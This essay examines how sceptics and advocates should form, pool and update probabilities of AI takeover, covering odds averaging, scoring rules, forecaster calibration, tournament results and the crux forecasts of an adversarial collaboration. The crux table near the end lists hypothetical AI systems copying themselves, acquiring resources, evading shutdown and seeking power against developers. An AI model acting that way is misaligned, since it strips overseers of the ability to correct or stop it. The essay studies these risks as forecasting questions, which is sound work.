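When people never study AI takeover because it seems ridiculous to them, their indifference shows only how the idea strikes them at first glance. They probably far outnumber the specialists, and sceptics sometimes feel that their silence should count, since astronomers don't defer to astrologers, who have spent much more time on astrology. But astronomers are justified in ignoring astrology because its predictions have failed when people tested them, and nobody can yet test a prediction of takeover in this way. Among AI researchers, moreover,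 the probability given at first glance seems to be nearer to 5% than to zero.

### Averaging 0.1% and 20%

Suppose the sceptic has allowed for all of this and decides that one advocate's credence deserves as much weight as her own. Hers is 0.1% and his is 20%. She now has to combine, or pool, the two, and the result depends heavily on the method she uses.

The obvious way to combine her 0.1% and his 20% is to average them, which gives 10.05%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. Her odds are 1:999 and his are 1:4, so the pooled odds are about 1:63, or a probability of about 1.6%.

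If she gives the advocate a weight of *w* instead of a half, the ordinary average becomes (1 − *w*) × 0.1% + *w* × 20%. In the geometric method, she raises her odds to the power 1 − *w* and his to the power *w*, then multiplies the two results.

| Weight she gives the advocate | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.6% |
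| 75% | 15% | 5.9% |

The sceptic reaches the advocate's 5% by giving his estimate about a quarter of the weight if she uses the ordinary average. If she uses the geometric mean, she has to give it about 72%, more than she gives her own.

The methods give such different results only when people's probabilities are far apart. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of a natural pandemic by taking the geometric mean of its members' probabilities. Six forecasters gave answers between 10% and 30%. The geometric mean was 22%, and an ordinary average would have been 23%.

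The ordinary average of the sceptic's and the advocate's numbers looks lopsided because it multiplies hers by about a hundred and only halves his. If she had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would still have been about 10%, so a thousandfold change in her estimate would have made no visible difference. In percentage points, however, the two changes are equal, at 9.95 points each. Whether she can reasonably object depends on what she thinks the disagreement is.

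A lorry driver comes to an old bridge. One engineer tells her that it has a 20% chance of collapsing under her load, and another says 0.1%. She knows that exactly one of them has seen the correct plans, but has no idea which. The correct way to combine their numbers is to average them, which gives a 10.05% chance of collapse, so she should find another route. The average would barely change if the second engineer had said one in a million, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the first engineer saw the correct plans. This is the formula that Ord and colleagues used for flawed arguments, with the advocate's number put in as the risk if the sceptic is wrong.

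Perhaps neither engineer has seen any plans, and both have glanced at the bridge and guessed. People who guess at small risks tend to be wrong by a factor, such as three or ten times too high or too low. A guess of 20% is therefore a noisy estimate, and doesn't mean that there is an even chance that the risk really is 20%. The driver should adjust the higher estimate down and the lower one up by about the same factor, which is what taking the geometric mean does. If the higher guess dominated merely because it was higher, that would be an artefact of the arithmetic. Her credence should still be a little above 1.6%, because she is still unsure of the true risk and, as with the four cars, the worst possibilities contribute most to the mean.

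The order in which people combine their numbers and update on new evidence also affects the simple average, but not the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose something happens that is ten times as probable if a takeover is coming as if none is. The sceptic's 0.1% should rise to about 1%, and the advocate's 20% to about 71%. If they average these new numbers, they get 36%. If they had averaged first and then updated, they would have got 53%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14% in either order.

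This apparent fault in the ordinary average comes from holding the weights fixed, as the driver's case shows. The advocate thought takeover more likely than the sceptic did, so he gave the new evidence a higher chance of appearing. When it does appear, the sceptic has a reason to trust him more. If the advocate's weight rises from 50% to 74%, as the rules of probability require, averaging afterwards also gives 53%.

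The geometric mean has a worse problem with extreme answers. A single answer of zero makes the pooled figure zero, however many others disagree. The Wikipedia table lists two such answers, from Andreessen and Sutton. Even without zeros, the result depends on distinctions that hardly anyone can make reliably. If the sceptic says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the geometric mean with the advocate's 20% falls from 1.6% to 0.05%.

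A sceptic who takes an ordinary weighted average of her probability and an advocate's should treat the weight on his estimate as her probability that his picture of AI is right. If she gives his estimate a weight of a quarter, she should believe there is a one in four chance that the risk is about 20%. She might believe that after hearing his reasons, but she shouldn't choose the weight out of modesty or courtesy.

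The result also depends on whose numbers she uses. If she gives half the weight to her own 0.1% and splits the rest equally between the tournament's AI experts at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%, she gets 0.9%, ignoring differences between the events being forecast. That is a large concession, nine times her original figure, but still far below 5%.

If she prefers to defer to the AI researchers, she has to choose between their median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%. With the median, she reaches 5% only if she abandons her own view completely, but with the mean she only has to give the researchers 30% of the weight. The mean would be the right figure if each of the 1,321 respondents were equally likely to have the correct picture, including those who answered 70%. But the survey took about 15 minutes, and some of the people who gave high answers may have meant little more than that they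 were alarmed. Before she lets those answers triple the group's estimate, she needs to know what the respondents had in mind, which she can't learn from the numbers alone.

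## Can anyone's number be shown to be well calibrated?

A sceptic who can't tell what other people had in mind might still trust their numbers if they had often been right before, just as she trusts a good weather forecaster without asking about the physics. Forecasting platforms have good records overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

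Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers, so anyone who vouches for a takeover estimate has to point to a record of forecasting other things. The sceptic needs to know how people grade forecasts before judging how much that record supports the estimate.

### Two ways to grade a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, if it rains and 0.2², or 0.04, if it stays dry.

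The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It is ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it rains and ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better.

Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 20% and reports it, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting 5% to sound decisive worsens it to 0.18, and reporting 50% to be safe worsens it to 0.25.

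The rules differ most over unlikely events:

| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Brier score if it happens | Log score if nothing happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.051 | −3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Under the log score, a forecaster who says 0.1% gains about 0.05 on one who says 5% each time the event doesn't happen, and loses about 3.9 each time it does. Over a long series of unlikely events, she therefore scores worse if more than about one in 79 of them happens. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong even once gets an infinite penalty. When an event happens, the Brier score penalises a forecast of 0% only slightly more than one of 5%.

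### Three ways to support a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no record of this kind can support an estimate of existential risk from AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail here.

One way to show that a number is well calibrated is to count past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data the insurer uses, but it is still accurate enough to set a premium. Proposed reference classes for AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody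 can learn from these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Estimates for asteroids combine deduction with counting. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often similar ones arrive and how much damage they do. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. Carlsmith splits the problem into six premises, but the probability of each is still a judgement.

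The remaining option is to trust the judgement of forecasters who have a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works well for geopolitics. They doubt that it can work for extinction, because extinction is rare and unlike the events in any forecaster's record, and because we would learn the outcome too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues contrast an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood, which is 1 in 8 million and comes from counting, with the chance of a war with North Korea, for which there may be no reference class. People still have to plan for such a war. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's observation that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation,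 a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class would have given a different base rate. The problem is worse for AI takeover, because the available classes resemble it less and their base rates differ more.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how hard it is to test whether forecasts of rare events are well calibrated. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that nobody could ever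 detect it if a forecaster systematically overestimated small risks.

These figures assume that F and G answer different sets of questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which events happened in each set. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions would not affect the difference.

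The saving is easy to calculate. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. On a question with a true probability *p* below ε, F's expected advantage under the log score is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)).

Averaged over all questions, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference between their scores on the same question is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions, his average advantage must be about 1.645 times its standard error, so

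ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(ε²/4*N*), which gives *N* ≈ 10.8/ε².

With a 1% minimum, *N* is about 108,000. When the questions differ, the variance of each forecaster's score is about 0.25 regardless of ε, and *N* rises to about 21.6/ε⁴, or 2.2 billion at the same 1% minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of a hundred million is lower because it leaves out the constant factor of 21.6.

The requirement falls again if every question is about a rare event with a true probability between 0 and 1%, because F and G then disagree on every question instead of one in a hundred.

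| Questions used to compare F and G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions of every kind | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same questions of every kind | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all about rare events | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The numbers in the last two rows are slightly too low, because the calculation assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when few events happen. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 140,000 questions of every kind, or 1,400 about rare events. On those 1,400, G's forecasts imply 14 events, but only about seven happen.

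A cruder test needs even fewer questions. If someone gives 5% to each of 59 unrelated events and none of them happens, either her figures were too high or she was lucky, since the chance of that result would be just under 5% if her figures were right. For forecasts of 1%, the same test takes 299 events. The test can therefore detect exaggerated small risks at the probabilities where advocates and sceptics usually disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about much smaller probabilities, because it would take about three million questions to show in this way that one-in-a-million forecasts were too high.

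Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage exaggeration. They say that because the log score penalises low estimates so heavily, a forecaster with a range of estimates should report one near the top. But if she is evenly torn between 0.1% and 2%, she gets her best expected score by reporting the mean, 1.05%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the mean of the range. That mean is also her credence, for the same reason that the driver choosing among four cars should use the mean risk of brake failure.

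Forecasts for 2100 also cannot be scored for decades, which is why the tournament paid people for predicting one another's forecasts. This method is called reciprocal scoring, and in some trials, including one on Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it works only if thinking harder brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The tournament has now published its medians, so entrants in a second tournament could do well by copying them.

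### What would a good record on rare events prove?

The 59 events in the crude test can't be AI takeovers. They might be volcanic eruptions, coups and bank failures, so the sceptic would have to decide whether skill at forecasting these carries over to AI takeover. This is the reference-class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a person with an excellent record of forecasting elections, whom nobody should believe when she announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

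A person's record on unrelated events can expose a bad habit in how they choose probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of Ed, who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. If Ed answers every unfamiliar question this way, his answers to a few dozen of them will show that his 5% means very little, and a sceptic should then ignore his 5% for AI takeover too. She would learn much less from testing someone who got his 5% from a detailed argument about AI, because that argument could be right or wrong regardless of how well he estimates the risk of eruptions.

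Even a large reference class may not be enough to calibrate an estimate. Titotal discusses researchers who recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that larger attacks were steadily rarer, following a regular trend line. He extended the line to an attack that would kill everyone and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand and the line has to continue for another factor of ten million. If it curves down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

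He adds that errors about extinction can be huge because its probability has no natural limits. Someone who has no idea of Tanzania's population still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong her guess can be. A probability can be one in a trillion or lower, and we can't use common sense to set a minimum. He concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative.

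Some forecasters don't accept that the lack of a reference class is so damaging. A staff member at the forecasting website Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor with the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter before the invasion, respected publications ran articles saying Russia would probably not attack. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could use the forecast to follow the danger as news arrived, although nobody could have derived it from a table of similar invasions.

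One successful forecast is little evidence of calibration, and countries have invaded their neighbours many times. But people have since followed a suggestion in the same reply, which is to keep track of who is repeatedly wrong about AI over short periods. If some people are always surprised by what AI can do, their views on where it is going should count for less.

A forecasting record can also cover longer periods than critics sometimes assume. *Long range subjective probability* used questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock had put to specialists in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be settled until 2022. Changes in borders and nuclear status are slow and rare, as a gradual AI takeover would be. The researchers could score the forecasts because the same question applied to many borders or many countries without nuclear weapons.

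### What the tournament's settled questions showed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test so far, because its participants forecast both AI's near future and the chance that AI would cause extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

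| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a log score of −2.5 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets −3.8. Both scores are poor, but a single miss would prove little, since about one in 43 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should happen. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration. But language models improved at all these tasks together, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

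Both groups expected too much progress on the climate questions, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. This weakens an advocate's case for trusting the experts, who also gave higher estimates of extinction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists generally expect new technology to progress fast, and AI happened to be the case where it did.

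Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat trend extension. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured predictions that little would change.

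The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who did well on the settled questions were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor advocates can claim that the better forecasters tend to share their view.

Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, had expected this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. If both sides expect the same thing next year, next year's events can't show which of them is right about 2100. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect an answer after two years. He also warned that the truth need not lie between the two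 groups' estimates.

### Have people kept underestimating AI since then?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it too. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. A reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

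The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

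Todd expects AI to be transformative and chose the forecasts he reviewed, but he counts his own failures, and the results are public. He also reports that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey about several tests of AI models and found that most of the median forecasts were close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People who follow the field seem able to predict test scores a year ahead fairly well, while forecasts from less specialised groups, or over longer periods, seem to have underestimated progress more often.

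This record matters to a sceptic whose low credence depends on slow progress. Suppose she thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and that takeover had a 2% chance if it did, for a total of 0.2%. If she raises the 10% to 50%, her total becomes 1%. Even if she became certain that superintelligence would arrive by then, her total would only reach 2%. The record gives her no reason to change the 2% estimate itself, because none of the forecasts tested whether a superintelligence would take over.

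Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, raises a similar problem for advocates with good records. Some of them earned their reputations by extending trends in AI's abilities when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. The technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but his predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Whether AI takes over depends partly on what governments, companies and voters do, so even people who were right about the technology have a weaker claim to be right about takeover.

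### Two percent or one in thirty million?

People also have trouble with small probabilities. The tournament's organisers describe two opposite errors in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023). People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. On this account, the worry that a survey measures can come from the survey itself.

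What people do isn't a reliable guide to what they believe either. According to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events but give those events too little weight when they make repeated choices. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people in a field study thought the risk of another had fallen, yet they behaved more cautiously. A researcher who inferred their beliefs from their behaviour would have concluded that they thought the risk had risen.

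The tournament's survey of college graduates gives some idea of how large these errors can be. When 912 graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates for 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up that used the "1 in X" format, the medians were 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, according to the organisers' report, which titotal quotes. The two estimates for AI differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 700, whatever the true risk is.

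The form of the answer may not be the only cause, because the examples people saw first, including the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, may have lowered the later answers. But the use of percentages may have raised the earlier answers, since people mostly see percentages for elections and exam results, where figures far below 1% are rare. Showing everyone the same examples and varying only the form of the answer would separate the two effects.

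Titotal suggests that an estimate of 5% may spread by imitation. If a prominent thinker guesses 5%, others will start from that figure, and it will eventually look like the moderate position. If the thinker had guessed 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

A sceptic can test her number by restating it in other ways. A credence of 0.1% is 1 in 1,000, or 300 times the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning, which the organisers used as an example. If she was content with 0.1% but finds 1 in 1,000 far too high, she hasn't yet settled on a credence. An advocate whose number is 5% can ask himself whether he thinks takeover is exactly as likely as a 20-sided die landing on a 1. Morris reports plans for comparisons like these and for testing skilled forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities.

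### Are AI forecasters any better?

AI models can answer thousands of questions, so it is much easier to collect a long forecasting record from them than from people. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute cites this result as a reason to take its dashboard of AI risk forecasts seriously. Alexander (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

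In the newest comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual AI system.

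Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, which suits AI, and that the longer questions requiring more judgement are still open. Companies whose forecasters compete with AI have a reason to find fault with the tests, but this objection bears directly on takeover, because a question about extinction by 2100 is very far from being short-term or rich in data.

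Alexander asks how quickly the models' skill fades on less ordinary questions. Some of these are conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on these. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the models are still behind the best superforecasters. Most useful questions about takeover are conditional, because people want to know how likely takeover is if a company builds superintelligence or if governments agree to slow down.

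Forecasts of AI progress are another weak point. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts told him they didn't think there was a real problem with the forecasts, and events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But if AI models do underestimate AI progress as humans do, their low forecasts of AI takeover in the next few years may be too low. Their higher forecasts for 2100 could still be too high if they derive from the writing of people worried about AI.

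The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure part of this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it from that point as many times as they like to see how often each outcome follows. The same method could test small probabilities. An outcome with a 1% chance should occur about ten times in a thousand replays, so a model that had given it 5% would be clearly wrong. Passing this test would show that a model can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance in a world with fixed rules, but forecasting takeover requires judging how a new kind of player would change the rules.

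## What evidence should move the two sides, and has it?

People who assign a probability to AI takeover can check whether they revise it properly when something new happens, even though nobody can yet show that such a probability is well calibrated. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the revision.

### How far a piece of evidence goes

In its odds form, the rule is

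new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a burglar is in her garden, and then her dog barks. The dog would bark at a burglar 90% of the time, but it also barks at foxes on 30% of ordinary nights. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so the chance of a burglar rises only to about 3 in 1,000.

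Going from 0.1% to 5% multiplies a sceptic's odds by about 53, so she needs evidence that is about 53 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. An advocate at 20% would fall to 5% after seeing evidence 4.75 times as likely if no takeover is coming. A single good finding might be enough for him, but she would need something like two findings that are each seven times as likely if a takeover is coming, or four that are each 2.7 times as likely. Her findings would also have to be separate, so ten articles about one incident would count as one finding.

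| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Sceptic who starts at 0.1% | Advocate who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 56% |
| 53 | 5.0% | 93% |

The table assumes that the two agree on how strong the evidence is. If they always do, his odds remain about 250 times hers whatever happens, and evidence strong enough to raise her probability to 5% raises his to 93%. In percentage points, moderately strong alarming evidence widens the gap between them, while reassuring evidence narrows it because his probability has much further to fall. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that either of them is reasoning badly.

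### Why nobody can plan to be persuaded

Advocates sometimes tell a sceptic that she will come round to their view in a few years. If she believes that, she should already agree with them, because her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Ord and colleagues used the same kind of weighted average to allow for flawed arguments.

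Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI takeover at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 1% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 1%. If they find nothing, her estimate must fall to about 0.091%, because her current estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Likewise, an advocate who says that a warning sign would alarm him further must become a little less worried if the years pass without one.

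The rule also limits how open to persuasion a very confident person can claim to be. If the sceptic's credence is 0.1%, she can assign at most a 10% chance to its being 1% or higher on a given future date, and at most a 2% chance to its being 5% or higher. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that news by 2030 will raise her credence to 5%, it should be at least 1% today.

### Eight weeks of argument

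Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe the most thorough attempt to find evidence that both sides would accept. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the earlier tournament. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists with a knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

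The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Everyone argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

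The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than takeover, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project by moving some probability from catastrophe to takeover.

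After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3, so the ratio between them shrank from about 330 to about 210. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

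Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians, from 0.0001% to 55% across both groups. The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed, finishing at 2% and 2.4%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because in a survey at the end both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Which argument a person starts from can determine most of the probability they arrive at, as with the lists of safeguards and requirements that Hanania and Soares drew up.

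The two groups still disagreed when the question didn't require AI to kill everyone. Asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the advocates gave a median of 32%.

### What would change their minds?

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and an hour on each of four, estimating how likely the event was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it happened. Before they answered these questions, the median credence in catastrophe was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% in the concerned group.

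| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
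| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row needn't come from one person.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the final question from the answer to a crux. An event that would alarm everyone ranks low if nobody thinks it will happen. For each group, the highest-ranked crux that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't move at all if alignment researchers,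 whose opinions mattered a great deal to the concerned group, became less worried.

Participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trusted changed their minds, there would be a good reason for it, not that they would copy their friends. But a sceptic who gives no weight to alignment researchers becoming less worried is treating their judgement as worthless even when it moves towards her own. That is hard to defend, since many of those researchers would have to give up a view they had built a career on.

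Six cruxes were uninformative to the median member of either group. They included two questions that people often bring up in arguments about AI: whether American economic growth would average 4%, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

The crux most likely to reduce disagreement concerned evaluators and named METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The calculation for one pair of participants, called Blake and Yael in the report, shows that even this crux could reduce disagreement only a little. Blake, a sceptic, gave a probability of 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

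- If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would grow to about 30 points.
- If they didn't, Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that they would find them, and Yael a 31.5% chance. The researchers pooled these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. With that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. Nearly everyone expected the crux to help, if at all, because nothing would be found and the concerned group would relax, and few expected a finding that would frighten the sceptics.

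The answers to other questions would probably widen the gap between the groups. The concerned group thought the five alignment researchers would probably stay worried. If they did, its median would rise to 32%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

These conditional forecasts are fragile. Asked to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events, the concerned group gave a median credence of 37% when participants had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. The group also expected new policies to have little effect on its forecasts, but three members lowered theirs that same spring because of policy. The 22 participants were chosen for how strongly they disagreed, so ordinary sceptics and advocates may be easier to move.

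### The cruxes that are becoming clear

Most of the questions run until 2030, but a few are already far along. Now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, it is hard to see how the question about novel mathematics could resolve as no. The median sceptic gave a yes twice the probability that the median concerned participant did, so the result favours the sceptics by a factor of two, although ten-minute guesses from small groups are weak evidence. Neither group expected a yes to change its estimate of the risk much. The sceptics said they would stay at 0.12%, and the concerned group said it would come down to 20%.

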